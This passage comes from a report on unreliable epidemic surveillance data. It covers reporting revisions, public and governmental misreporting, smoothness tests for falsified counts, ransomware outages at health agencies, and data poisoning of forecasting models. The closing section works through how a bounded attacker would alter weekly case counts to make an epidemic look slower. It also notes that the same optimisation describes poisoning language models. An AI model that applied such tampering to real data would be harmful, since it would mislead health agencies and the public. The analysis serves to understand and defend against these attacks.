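Dividing by a small share also magnifies other errors. If the agency makes its estimate after three days, when 60% of cases have been reported, 60 duplicate reports add 100 cases to the estimate. If it makes the estimate after one day, when perhaps 10% have been reported, the same 60 duplicates add 600. Faster estimates are therefore more sensitive to small mistakes.

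Percentages need a different correction from counts. Counts usually rise as late reports come in, but *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* points out that a fraction can move either way, because its numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests are positive and laboratories report positive results faster. If 80 positives and 400 negatives have arrived by Monday, the positive share appears to be 16.7%. It falls to 10% once the remaining results come in, and an analyst could mistake that revision for a real decline.

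### Forecasts that repeat a false spike

Most forecasts begin from the latest counts, so an error in those counts can carry over into predictions for the weeks ahead. Joshi and colleagues, of the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University, give an example. Case counts were trending downwards when a data quality problem produced large false spikes, and several forecasts then predicted similar spikes. The group uses a chart of these counts to explain why it built a system for checking incoming data.

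The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it is limited evidence because Joshi and colleagues do not say how much the forecasts' overall accuracy fell or whether any official acted on the forecasts. It does show that agreement between forecasts offers little reassurance when they all use the same faulty data stream.

England's figures give an idea of how large the forecast errors could be. On 4 October, the crudest forecast, which repeats the latest count, would have predicted 21,140 cases a day for the following week, 79% more than the average that England went on to report. A model that extrapolated the weekend's growth would have done far worse. Forecasters could have avoided both mistakes by using specimen dates or reading the note on the dashboard. But a program that downloads only the numbers would not receive the note.

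### Backfill and the accuracy of forecasts

Backfill, the later revision of reported figures, is harder to notice than a false spike. It affects almost every update, usually without making any single figure look wrong. *Back2Future* (2021) attributes it partly to limited surveillance resources and partly to poor coordination between health institutes and government. Backfill can damage a forecasting model because agencies revise both the model's input data and the counts it is meant to predict.

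*Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* reports that revisions to figures for influenza-like illness in the United States can be as large as 25% in either direction and can continue for 40 weeks. That is longer than a typical influenza season, so a model may have to forecast a whole season without final figures for any of it.

These errors follow a pattern, so they do not cancel out over a season. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* found that the initial influenza figures are generally too low early in the season and too high towards its end. Early in the season, a model that uses these figures uncorrected may forecast a peak that is too low and too late. Later, it may forecast an epidemic that lasts too long. A hospital that planned its beds from such forecasts could have too few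 at the peak and keep beds open for weeks longer than needed.

*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its real-time estimates differed most from later ones near the peaks in hospitalisations, when the real-time ones suggested that the epidemic was still growing. The health system repeatedly revised some of the data, though the figures for influenza and for RSV, another respiratory virus, were much more stable. Revisions probably don't fully explain the problem, because forecasts of respiratory disease tend to be worse near a peak anyway.

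Backfill also makes it easy to overrate a model. A researcher who tests it a year later will usually download the corrected data, which nobody had at the time. If the latest week's count was first reported as 300 and later revised to 500, the model starts from 500, although forecasters that week had only the first figure. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* calls the use of real-time data critically important and often overlooked. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes Delphi's public database, which stores both the date of the events and the date the group issued each figure. Researchers can therefore test a model fairly, using only the data that forecasters could have had on a given day. Many other sources keep no convenient record of their revisions.

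Some researchers deliberately test models on final data. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* did so to compare models under ideal conditions, and acknowledged that revisions substantially affect accuracy. The results of such tests are an upper limit on real-time performance. In an example from *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, a signal that rises two weeks before hospital admissions but takes a week to reach the agency provides only one week's warning.

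Data revisions have already complicated a comparison between an AI system and human-run forecasting. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examined a Google system's forecasts for past dates, which used corrected data, against forecasts that CDC's ensemble had made at the time. In the nine cases with the largest revisions to the latest count, unreliable data had clearly distorted the CDC ensemble's forecasts, while the Google system had the corrected figure. Because these cases were chosen for their large revisions, they show how backfill can ruin a forecast but not how often it does. A fair test is possible when systems make their forecasts in real time from the same unfinished data, as they did in a trial where a system called ERA came first for all three diseases.

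## What happens when people or governments misreport on purpose?

Late reports correct the count when they eventually arrive, but a false answer usually stays in the record because the person who gave it has no reason to correct it. This matters most for behaviour that leaves no laboratory result, such as wearing a mask, because modellers may have little data on it beyond what people tell them.

Kenyan law required masks in public from April 2020, with harsh fines. *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared what people in Ugunja subcounty said with what they did. The researchers phoned 1,960 people about recent outings and sent observers to 71 villages and 10 weekly markets. On the phone, people admitted to wearing no mask on 12% of outings. The observers saw no mask on 90% of the 9,533 people they watched, and only 5% wore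 one correctly. For trips to market, 92% of the answers were that the person "always" wore a mask, but only 6% of the people observed at markets had one over their mouth and nose.

The comparison is rough. Most of the phone calls took place weeks before the observations, and the two did not follow the same people. Almost 70% of the phone respondents were women, compared with about 40% of the people observed. Still, the gap was similar for both sexes and all age groups, and it is too large for these differences to explain most of it. Some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the caller wanted, so the gap doesn't prove that everybody lied to avoid a fine. The study covered one subcounty, although Su and colleagues call it national.

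Other gaps are smaller. In Bangladesh, more than 80% of people in a phone survey in April 2020 said they wore masks, according to *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*. Observers found 51% wearing one in late May and only 26% a month later. Because mask-wearing changed so quickly, part of the difference between the April and May figures may reflect a real change in behaviour. For vaccination, Su and colleagues cite misreporting rates of about 5% to 15%, but they attribute these to delays, incomplete registries and misclassification, which are errors rather than deliberate misreporting. A modeller therefore can't apply a correction for mask reporting in Kenya to vaccination, or even to masks in another country.

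### A game between the public and a health agency

Su and colleagues tried to model lying as a signalling game in which members of the public are the senders and a health agency is the receiver. Every week the agency asks people whether they are vaccinated and whether they wear a mask. A person may do both, one or neither, and may claim any of these, truthfully or not. About 30% of people don't answer.

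Only people who skip the vaccine or the mask have a reason to lie. An unvaccinated worker might keep a job by claiming to be vaccinated, for example. The model gives a false claim about vaccination a reward of 1 and a false claim about masks a reward of 0.5. Two things count against lying. The reward shrinks when the epidemic is bad, because closures and restrictions hurt everyone, and people place some value on the agency understanding them correctly. In simplified form,

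*gain from a lie = reward × e^(−aR) − λ × accuracy lost*

Here *R* is the average number of people each infected person infects under current protection, *a* sets how strongly the epidemic reduces the reward, and *λ* is the value people place on accuracy. With the paper's settings (*a* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2), the reward for lying about masks is 0.18 when *R* is 2 and 0.30 when *R* is 1, while the penalty for lost accuracy is at most 0.2. So lying becomes more attractive as the epidemic comes under control.

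The agency can't check who wears a mask, but it can count hospital admissions, which the model sets at 5% of symptomatic infections. It predicts admissions from the public's answers and compares the prediction with the real count. Suppose nearly everyone claims to wear a mask, so the agency expects 20 admissions, but 50 patients are admitted. The agency concludes that fewer people are protected than reported. It gives less weight to explanations that fit the admissions badly, and if the prediction error exceeds a set tolerance, it changes its recommendations on vaccination and masks to reduce the error.

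Su and colleagues studied three equilibria, which are stable patterns in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. They simulated each one 100 times with 10,000 people over 26 weeks, and counted the epidemic as under control once *R* fell below 1. The low starting levels were 5% for vaccination and 10% for masks, and the higher levels were 15% for both.

| Who lies | Name of the equilibrium | Control from low protection | Control from higher protection |
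|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Separating | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| Some of the people who don't comply | Partial pooling | Week 24 | Week 9 |
| Everyone who doesn't comply | Pooling | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |

Lies delay control of the outbreak because they lead the agency to overestimate how many people are protected and respond too weakly. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism, but the two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence. If every respondent claims to be vaccinated and masked, the answers contain no information, and the agency can rely only on its prior beliefs and hospital admissions. The simulated agency could tolerate fewer lies early in the outbreak, when few people had protection, than later.

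When Su and colleagues raised the share of people who did not answer, control was also delayed, by roughly seven weeks in the honest population. Changing the rewards for lying delayed it by about two weeks. The comparison depends on how much they changed each setting, but it suggests that an agency should worry about people who refuse a survey as well as those who lie in it.

### How far to trust the simulations

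Su and colleagues set the rates of lying in advance, at 5% to 15% for vaccination and 40% to 80% for masks, so the simulations do not predict how many people will lie. The vaccination range comes from studies of survey accuracy, in which much of the disagreement was accidental. The paper gives no source for the rewards. According to a derivation in its appendix, universal honesty can't last if lying about masks brings any reward, but the main text says everyone would tell the truth if they valued accuracy enough. Week 17 is therefore best read as an ideal case.

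A more serious problem is that the simulated public does what the agency recommends. The simulation uses the recommended levels of vaccination and masking to calculate the next week of the epidemic, even when many people are lying about both. Someone who distrusts the agency enough to deceive it may well ignore its advice too, and the epidemic would then be controlled later or not at all.

The method was also tested against weak alternatives. In one, nobody reported anything and the agency made no recommendations. In another, the agency's recommendations changed randomly from week to week. Outperforming these policies shows that responding to an epidemic helps, which few people would dispute. A fairer comparison would be with an agency that skipped the survey and responded only to hospital admissions. The pooling equilibrium comes close to this because its survey answers are uninformative,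 and the agency still gained control of the epidemic by week 18 when initial protection was higher.

The order of the results is more believable than the exact weeks. Su and colleagues report control at week 24 in one experiment and week 22 in another under apparently the same conditions. With their settings, each infected person would infect about 2.9 others without any protection, but their formula for the vaccination level needed to stop the epidemic holds only when that number is below about 1.8.

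A more informative test used real vaccination and hospital figures from 52 US jurisdictions over 27 weeks, with several kinds of false reports added. The method's estimates of vaccination had about 72% less error than the best alternative when the false reporting depended on risk, 34% less when it was persistent and 21% less when it was coordinated.

The method did about as well as simpler ones when the errors were random and averaged out to zero. When the bias drifted over time, it did worse than methods that used the raw reports. Such drift is realistic because the rewards for lying change whenever a government introduces or drops a rule. An agency would need to know which kind of distortion its reports contained before choosing the method. The researchers knew this only because they had created the distortions themselves.

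Su and colleagues show that a small share of false COVID-19 posts accounted for most of the spread of such posts online. Misinformation therefore has a structure, but this finding is little evidence of how people answer a health survey.

### Deaths missing from official counts

The game assumes that hospital figures are honest. If the officials who publish them also have a reason to misreport, the agency can no longer rely on the figures to check the public's answers and needs a source that those officials don't control.

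For COVID-19, the most useful source has been the total number of deaths from all causes. Researchers estimate how many people would have died in a normal year and subtract that from the actual number of deaths to get excess mortality. Dividing excess mortality by the official number of COVID-19 deaths gives an undercount ratio, which should be near 1 if the official count is right. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) did this for 103 countries and territories, using deaths from 2015 to 2019 to set the expected level. The table gives some of its rounded figures, which run to different dates between August 2020 and June 2021.

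| Country | Official COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Undercount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |
| Nicaragua | 140 | 7,000 | 51 |
| Uzbekistan | 630 | 20,000 | 31.5 |
| Russia | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Peru | 190,000 | 190,000 | 1.0 |
| France | 110,000 | 72,000 | 0.7 |

France's ratio is below 1, probably because measures against COVID-19 also prevented deaths from influenza. Peru's was 2.7 until the government adopted a broader definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its past figures. The earlier count had missed most of the deaths, but the narrow definition is enough to explain this without deliberate misreporting.

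An overwhelmed health system can produce the same gap. In a sample of municipalities in Lombardy, the first Italian region hit by COVID-19, 14,613 people died in March 2020, up from 5,438 a year earlier. *Estimating the severity of COVID-19* found that the regional government had registered only 4,712 COVID-19 deaths there, about half of the increase. Case counts can also fall short because health workers haven't found every patient. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the official count was nearly 2,000, and WHO's emergencies chief put the true size at two to four times the number of cases being found, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Cases in DRC May Be Four Times Official Tally, Says Who* (2026).

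A study published in September 2026 extended the comparison to 134 countries and territories. They had reported 5.08 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, but the researchers estimated 12.47 million, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר ישראלי* ("Israeli study"). Accounts of the study differ on what the governments did. King's College London's *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* (2026) says that more than half of governments "may have manipulated" their data, while Phelan (2026), in *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, writes that they either ignored or covered up the deaths. The gap of more than 7 million deaths is strong evidence that the counts were wrong, but the more cautious wording is right because Peru and Lombardy show that a large gap can arise without a cover-up.

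There is more evidence of intent in Russia. Its state statistical service counted 163,325 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, three times as many as the government's virus response centre. Different definitions could explain some of the gap, but the local officials who supplied the lower figure also had a reason to underreport. They risked punishment for high figures because their superiors saw infections and deaths as signs of bad management, a former Russian journalist told 10News' *In depth study says Russia is faking its COVID death toll*.

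A steady undercount, even a large one, may harm a forecasting model less than one that changes over time. In South Africa, excess deaths were 2.7 times the official count, but the two series rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.93. A model trained on the official series would forecast far too few deaths but could still get the timing of a wave right. But if officials report a shrinking share of deaths while the true number rises, the official series can hide the increase, as a reporting delay can in a nowcast.

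### Counts that are too smooth

Excess mortality takes months to calculate and requires a reliable register of deaths, but some statistical tests need only the suspect counts. One of them looks for numbers that vary too little.

In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 COVID-19 deaths a day. Kobak (2022), in *Underdispersion*, compared these figures with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur. Its variance, a measure of spread, equals its average. The Russian figures had an average of 794.7 and a variance of 10.6. When Kobak drew a million sets of random numbers from a Poisson distribution with the same average, only seven varied so little. Real deaths should vary even more than the Poisson distribution predicts, because infections come in clusters and offices close at weekends. The United States had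 a variance of more than 130,000 in the same week.

Kobak then tested 100 weeks of data from 237 countries and territories. To avoid flagging a country for a few unlucky weeks, he required at least 15 suspicious weeks in total or four in a row. The test flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. It also flagged 82 of Russia's 85 regions, but none of 60 US health jurisdictions. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death a week since the beginning of 2021. Eight of the ten countries with the highest undercount ratios also had suspiciously smooth data, which makes deliberate misreporting more likely in those eight than either finding would alone.

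In *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts*, Roukema (2021) applied a related test to daily cases. All eight countries he singled out, including Algeria, Turkey, Russia and Belarus, are also on Kobak's lists. He also found that countries with less press freedom tended to have smoother counts. This is consistent with officials falsifying data more readily when journalists can't expose them, though such countries may also differ in how their health offices work.

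Smooth numbers can have an innocent cause. A country might reach the limit of its testing capacity and report the same maximum every day. Kobak replies that most of the anomalies were in deaths, which were far fewer than cases, and that many occurred when the counts were below earlier peaks. Roukema suggests that an office might instead approve a fixed number of files each day. Kobak's reply works less well against this, since an office can set its quota at any level. Kobak accepts that the test is not definitive proof and that someone might spread real deaths evenly across the week without meaning any harm.

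Mongolia shows why Kobak's test needs support from other evidence. The test flagged the country's daily death counts as unusually smooth, but *The mortality burden related to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021* found fewer deaths than expected there in 2020, and similar rates of excess and reported COVID-19 deaths in 2021. There is no sign that whatever smoothed the daily counts also hid a large number of deaths.

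The result can also depend on which figures a researcher adds together. *Estimation of the probability of daily fluctuations of incidence of COVID-19* found that Moscow's counts varied too little but that the combined counts for the rest of Russia did not. Kobak tested each region separately, over a longer period, and found too little variation in almost all of them.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the figures are accurate. If the United States had halved every figure in that September week, the variance would still have been about 41 times the average, and the data would have passed with half the deaths missing. Smooth data would also pass a system that ranks incoming values by how unusual they look, because no single value stands out.

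Another test examines first digits. In many collections of numbers that range from small to very large, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who invent numbers often fail to reproduce this pattern, known as the Newcomb–Benford law. *Using the Newcomb–Benford law* argues that the test suits international comparisons because it works even when countries count cases differently. But like the smoothness test, it can miss counts that have all been halved, since halving leaves the pattern largely intact. It can also cast suspicion on honest reporting. If a country holds its outbreak to between 200 and 399 cases a day, every count will start with 2 or 3.

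These studies looked for false data but did not train surveillance models on it. Arithmetic shows one likely effect. An alarm set at two standard deviations above the average would go off at about 801 deaths if the threshold were calculated from the Russian week, compared with about 851 if the figures had ordinary random variation. If officials then stopped smoothing the figures, a normal day of 820 deaths would set off the alarm, and staff would investigate an outbreak when only the reporting had changed.

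### Altered labels in US health data

Officials can also change what a number appears to mean. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, compared versions of government health datasets and found that agencies had replaced the word "gender" with "sex" in many of them, including data on stroke deaths and tobacco use. They found substantial alterations in 114 of the 232 datasets they examined, and 106 of those involved this swap, according to *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data. Only 15 of the altered datasets carried any notice of the change.

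The agencies did not explain the edits, which Freilich and Kesselheim suspect were meant to comply with an executive order from President Trump. According to Euronews (2025), it is unclear whether anyone changed the numbers or only the labels. The edits are weaker evidence of false data than Russia's death counts, and they concern surveys and health statistics more than outbreak alerts.

New labels can still mislead a model. Some people answer a question about gender differently from one about sex, so a relabelled column can present their answers to one question as answers to another they were never asked. A program that looks for a column called "gender" may stop with an error, which staff would notice. A program already updated to accept either word will combine the two kinds of answer without a warning. The end of a surveillance programme leaves an obvious gap in the data, but an analyst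 who downloads a relabelled file has no reason to suspect a change unless the agency records it. For one of the altered datasets, the official change log was still empty on 1 May 2025.

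## What have cyberattacks done to surveillance data?

Most known cyberattacks on health agencies have stopped the flow of surveillance data, and the people who relied on it soon found out. When an official relabels a column, the data keep coming and analysts may never notice the change.

Security specialists call an outage a loss of availability, meaning that people can't get the data, though the records may be intact. In a loss of integrity, somebody has changed the data and people keep using them without knowing. (NIST's "availability poisoning" is different because it makes a model useless without cutting off its data.) An outage can still lead to false data, depending on how people fill the gap afterwards.

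### Maryland, December 2021

On 4 December 2021, the Maryland Department of Health detected intruders in its network and took its servers offline. The state later confirmed a ransomware attack, according to The MoCo Show's *Update on the Network Security Incident* (2022). It refused to pay the ransom, Route Fifty's *Maryland Health Department hit with ransomware* reports. Within hours, staff had cut the department's sites off from each other and from the internet. These precautions caused much of the outage.

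Testing and vaccination continued. Laboratories kept finding cases, but Maryland stopped publishing them. The table combines dates from the Maryland Department of Health (2021), Ryan's *Some 415 Marylanders died from COVID-19 in less than 30 days* (2021), and Maryland Matters' *A Month After Cyberattack, Health Officers and Lawmakers Detail Continued Outages*.

| Data | When they returned |
|---|---|
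| Vaccinations | 7 December |
| COVID-19 patients in hospital | 8 December |
| Statewide cases, tests and share of tests that were positive | 20 December |
| Deaths | 28 December |
| Local health officers' access to laboratory and early-warning systems | Still missing in January |

The department still described Delta as the most common variant on 20 December, so the outage covered the weeks when Omicron was arriving. For much of that time, the hospital figures were the best public sign of the new wave. WTOP's *Some Md. COVID data still missing from website after cyberattack* (2021) reported that the number of occupied beds had risen by nearly 45% since 3 December. But admissions follow infections by a week or more. CBS News' *Maryland Covid Case Data Remains Offline; Doctors Warn Of Surging Hospitalizations* reported that without case rates, hospitals could not project their admissions two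 weeks ahead.

When case reporting resumed, the count had grown by 28,541, and the share of tests that were positive had risen from 5.43% to 10.27%. Eight days later, the state added at least 415 deaths in one update, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Maryland Matters found that even after the dashboard returned, county health officers had no access to the system for notifiable diseases, the state's early-warning system for outbreaks or electronic laboratory reports. One county received its test results on paper, by courier. The 17 smaller counties, which used the state's laptops and email, had at first been unable to operate at all.

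The outage spread further because Baltimore took precautions. Baltimore City Health Department's *How the Maryland Department of Health potential system breach affects our COVID* (2021) explains that the city stopped downloading any state files to protect its own network. Its computers seemed unharmed, but it lost the data it used to detect suspicious patterns of illness.

### A gap that may have looked like good news

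Maryland's counts also feed national and global totals. Smith (2022) writes in *Home for the Holidays?* that federal agencies warned their staff about CDC's map of COVID-19 transmission, which was wrongly showing most Maryland counties as low. Under the thresholds that the Maryland State Department of Education (2021) set out for schools, a county could count as low if it had at most 10 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. A county whose reports never arrived could therefore count as low because it would appear to have no new cases.

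The error probably did not cover the whole state for the whole period. On 7 December, Baltimore described CDC's transmission figures as current. About a week later, The Talbot Spy's *High COVID-19 Community Transmission Levels Across Region* (2021) reported that CDC rated transmission as substantial in one county on Maryland's Eastern Shore and high in its neighbours. CDC also based its ratings on the share of positive tests, which may have kept some ratings from falling.

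### What the state said about its data

The Maryland Department of Health (2021) reported on 15 December that there was "no evidence of any data being compromised". That month, the state's chief information security officer said more specifically that he had no evidence of "unauthorized access to — or acquisition of — any data", according to The Cambridge Spy. That wording is mainly about theft. Neither statement mentions comparing the restored records with a clean copy, which is how an investigator would look for altered counts. The state's account is still believable, since a gang seeking a ransom gains little by changing COVID-19 case counts.

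### Brazil and other attacks

Intruders hit Brazil's Ministry of Health on 10 December 2021, six days after the Maryland attack. *Health Ministry of Brazil Hit by Two Ransomware Attacks in One Week* (Dissent, 2021) reports a second attack on the ministry four days later.

Besides locking people out, the first attackers used valid credentials to delete COVID-19 data and whole systems, which the ministry had to rebuild, according to The Cyber Post. Figures on cases, deaths and vaccinations were unavailable for nearly a month, and hospital managers struggled to plan beds, medicines and staff. Rodrigo Cruz, the ministry's executive secretary, insisted that no information had been lost and that there had been no blackout, because the ministry had kept publishing bulletins. This is hard to reconcile with the deletions, which he confirmed, unless the ministry recovered everything from other copies.

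The outage left InfoGripe, a Brazilian nowcasting system that estimates severe respiratory infections every week, with no data to analyse while Omicron was spreading. Once the data returned, it counted 98,400 cases in which symptoms had begun during the outage. The outage also broke the software link that normally copied each patient's vaccination status into the record of a severe infection. More of December's records therefore lacked this information, and the gaps often remained because state health teams had no time to fill them by hand. A model trained on those records to estimate how well vaccines work would have less data to learn from, and would be biased if the gaps were more common in some groups than in others.

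Ireland had experienced a similar attack that May. The Health Protection Surveillance Centre's *Reporting on epidemiology of COVID-19 from the national Computerised Infectious Disease Reporting* (2021) states that the attackers did not directly compromise the national disease database. The health service shut it down as a precaution, and many laboratories and local departments went back to paper. The attack also interrupted Ireland's reports to ECDC, according to a parliamentary answer in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2021).

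The attack made Ireland's case counts less reliable without altering them directly. While the database was down, officials took daily counts from the contact tracers' system, where the data had been through fewer checks. By the time staff cleared the backlog, doctors had diagnosed an estimated 75,000 cases. The extra work delayed some new reports in August, so some daily counts were too low and others too high. When normal reporting resumed on 2 September, the national total fell by about 1,700.

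Ransomware struck South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service in June 2024, during an mpox outbreak. The attackers deleted backup servers and parts of the main system, and results reached clinics late, according to SC Media's *Ransomware disrupts South Africa's National Health Lab*. An attack on an Ontario public health unit in January 2026 seems to have done less damage. The unit said its infectious disease systems were safe, according to Global News' *Infectious disease data safe from cyberattack, Ontario public health unit says* (2026).

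A recent outage in South Korea, caused by a fire, shows that an agency can preserve most of its case data by improvising. The national disease reporting system was unavailable from 26 September to 28 October 2025. Within a day, the disease control agency had set up a telephone hotline and online forms. For the diseases it later compared, the forms had captured 3,913 cases and the restored system held 4,098, a shortfall of under 5%. The shortfall for hepatitis C was larger, at 13%.

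### How an outage enters the training data

A modeller who downloads a data series a year after an attack may not know that the attack interrupted it. What the model learns then depends on how someone recorded and repaired the gap. The table shows an invented outbreak that peaks during an outage from Tuesday to Friday.

| Treatment of the gap | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
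| True cases | 100 | 160 | 220 | 240 | 200 | 150 | 120 | 1,190 |
| Zeros, with all late cases added on Saturday | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 970 | 120 | 1,190 |
| Late cases spread evenly from Tuesday to Saturday | 100 | 194 | 194 | 194 | 194 | 194 | 120 | 1,190 |
| A straight line from Monday to Saturday, without the late cases | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 120 | 870 |
| Zeros, with Saturday's spike then filtered out | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 280 |

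Zeros are a common problem because many databases use them for both "no cases" and "no report". *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (2021) describes one way to separate the two. When the latest count is zero, the program uses the average of the previous week's counts to calculate how likely a zero would be by chance, and leaves that day out if the probability is too low. A place that averages five cases a day would report none on fewer than 1% of days, so a zero there probably means a missing report. A place that averages one case a day would report none on 37% of days, so the test can't distinguish a true zero from a missing report there.

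Zeros that stay in the data can make an alarm less sensitive. The eight-week alarm from the first section had an average of 10 cases and a threshold of about 13. If an outage turns the last two counts into zeros, the average falls to 7.5, but the spread triples, so the threshold rises to about 17. An outbreak of 15 cases would have set off the alarm before the attack but not after it.

The catch-up spike can also distort forecasts. *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (2022) reports that large batches of late cases were "misleading the model". It describes a filter that rejected any daily count more than four times the median of roughly the last 70 days and replaced it with a value on a straight line between its neighbours. This protects a forecast from a false jump, but the late cases are real, and the filter as described deletes them without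 moving them back to the days on which they occurred. It also rejects only high values, so it would leave the zeros in place. Together, the deleted cases and the remaining zeros remove more than three quarters of the outbreak in the last row of the table.

The developers later switched to weekly totals because many places had stopped reporting daily. Weekly totals would completely correct the invented example, but not an outage of more than two weeks like Maryland's. Spreading Maryland's 28,541 late cases evenly over the 17 days gives a flat line of about 1,680 a day. The state had reported about 1,900 cases on the last day before the outage and 3,400 on 18 December, according to DCist's *Maryland COVID Dashboard Back Up Two Weeks After Cybersecurity Attack* (2021). The flat line is lower than both figures, perhaps because the state had restored only 90% of its data. A model trained on the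 flat line would learn that cases held steady just as a new variant arrived.

Some researchers fill gaps using data from earlier years instead. In 2018, Washington State sent no weekly reports of Legionnaires' disease for 30 weeks, then reported everything in week 52. *Evolution and main causes of the rising legionellosis incidence* spreads those 34 cases according to the weekly pattern of 2013 and 2014. This is reasonable for studying long-term trends but would be a poor choice for training an outbreak alarm, because it makes the missing weeks look normal.

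Correcting data can also make a model overconfident. *Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources with Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that correcting severe outliers often improves a forecast, but correcting values that were not wrong makes the past look smoother than it was. The model then predicts too narrow a range of future values.

There is some evidence that data anomalies affect real forecasts, but none of it isolates cyberattacks. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that anomalies caused unrealistic forecasts in a model that ranked among the top five in the main US comparison of COVID-19 forecasts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) tested the effect of removing every forecast affected by an outlier or a large revision. These made up 531 of 19,256 combinations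 of place, date and forecast horizon, or just under 3%. They generally scored worse than the rest, but by a similar amount for every method of combining forecasts. Such anomalies therefore have a small share in a national average, but they can still matter for an affected state.

### Has an intruder ever changed the figures?

None of the accounts of these attacks describes an intruder altering surveillance data to mislead a model. *Health Care Cybersecurity Challenges and Solutions Under the Climate of COVID-19* reviews six well-documented attacks from early 2020, which led to disruption, theft, impersonation and a defaced website, but no altered case counts. Six attacks are a small sample, and researchers mostly learn about attacks that somebody noticed. With no confirmed case, it makes sense to treat such tampering as hypothetical, but it may have happened without being detected.

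The attack on Brazil's health ministry came closest to data poisoning. Anyone who can delete the ministry's records with a valid account may also be able to edit them, and the edits would look like corrections by staff. Lapsus$ publicly claimed the attack, but an intruder who wanted to mislead a forecast would have good reason to keep it secret.

Routine revisions would make false changes to surveillance data harder to notice. After the Irish attack, officials rechecked the daily counts and raised those for the first week by about 2% to 6%, from 355 to 378 on one day, according to the Government of Ireland's *Updated COVID-19 case numbers for 15-26 May 2021* (2021). Nobody had reason to find these revisions suspicious, and a false change of the same size would have looked the same, especially as HPSC was already advising readers to interpret the period with caution.

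To prove tampering, an investigator needs an earlier copy of the data that the intruder could not reach, such as a signed and versioned archive. Backups may not be enough. The attackers in the South African case deleted backup servers, and an intruder could also wait until the false figures had been copied into every backup. Hospitals and laboratories might still have the original reports, but checking them one by one takes time, and an agency that has just spent weeks restoring its systems is unlikely to start without a specific reason.

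## How does poisoning change a forecasting model?

One false count can greatly change the forecast of a simple model fitted to a short series. Suppose a county reports 100, 120, 144 and 173 cases in four successive weeks. Cases are growing by 20% a week and doubling every 3.8 weeks. If the database shows 120 for the fourth week instead of 173, a program that fits a steady growth rate to the counts will estimate growth of about 7.6% a week and a doubling time of 9.5 weeks. Its forecast for four weeks later falls from about 359 cases to 179. A late batch of laboratory reports or an intruder could cause this error, and the effect on the forecast would be the same.

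The program takes the logarithm of each count, which turns steady growth into a straight line, and finds the slope of the line that fits best. For four weekly counts,

*slope = 0.3 × (log of week 4 − log of week 1) + 0.1 × (log of week 3 − log of week 2)*

The counts at either end therefore affect the slope three times as much as those in the middle. Statisticians call this kind of influence "leverage." The table shows what happens if one count is about 31% too low.

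| Count that is too low | Estimated weekly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.8 weeks |
| Week 1 (69 instead of 100) | 34% | 2.4 weeks |
| Week 2 (83 instead of 120) | 25% | 3.2 weeks |
| Week 3 (100 instead of 144) | 16% | 4.7 weeks |
| Week 4 (120 instead of 173) | 7.6% | 9.5 weeks |

The latest count has high leverage, and because of backfill it is also the count most likely to be incomplete. Analysts expect it to be revised, so they might not suspect tampering if an intruder lowered it. Using more weeks reduces the leverage of each count. With eight weeks of the same growth, a last count that is 31% too low would reduce the growth estimate only to about 16%. But using more weeks also makes the model slower to detect a real rise or fall in the epidemic's growth rate.

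### An attack as a two-level problem

Accidental errors can fall anywhere in the data, whereas an attacker can look for the changes that do the most damage. Security researchers write this search as one optimisation problem inside another:

*choose changes c that make A(m) as small as possible, where m is the model that best fits D + c, and no change in c is larger than L*

*D* is the original data, and *A* measures how far the trained model's output is from what the attacker wants. The limit *L* keeps the changes small enough to escape notice. The attacker controls only *c*. The agency then trains its model as usual, without knowing the data are false, and the attacker has to predict what that training will produce. The same formula describes poisoning a language model, with documents in place of counts.

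In the county example, suppose an attacker wants the epidemic to look slower and can change each count by at most 10%. The attacker would do best to raise the first two counts and lower the last two, giving 110, 132, 130 and 156. The estimated growth rate then drops from 20% to about 11%, and the doubling time rises to 6.7 weeks. If honest mistakes made each count 10% too high or 10% too low at random, this pattern would occur once in 16 times. With ten weeks of data, the most damaging pattern would occur once in 1,024 times. A model that forecasts well despite random errors may therefore forecast poorly when errors of the same size are deliberate.

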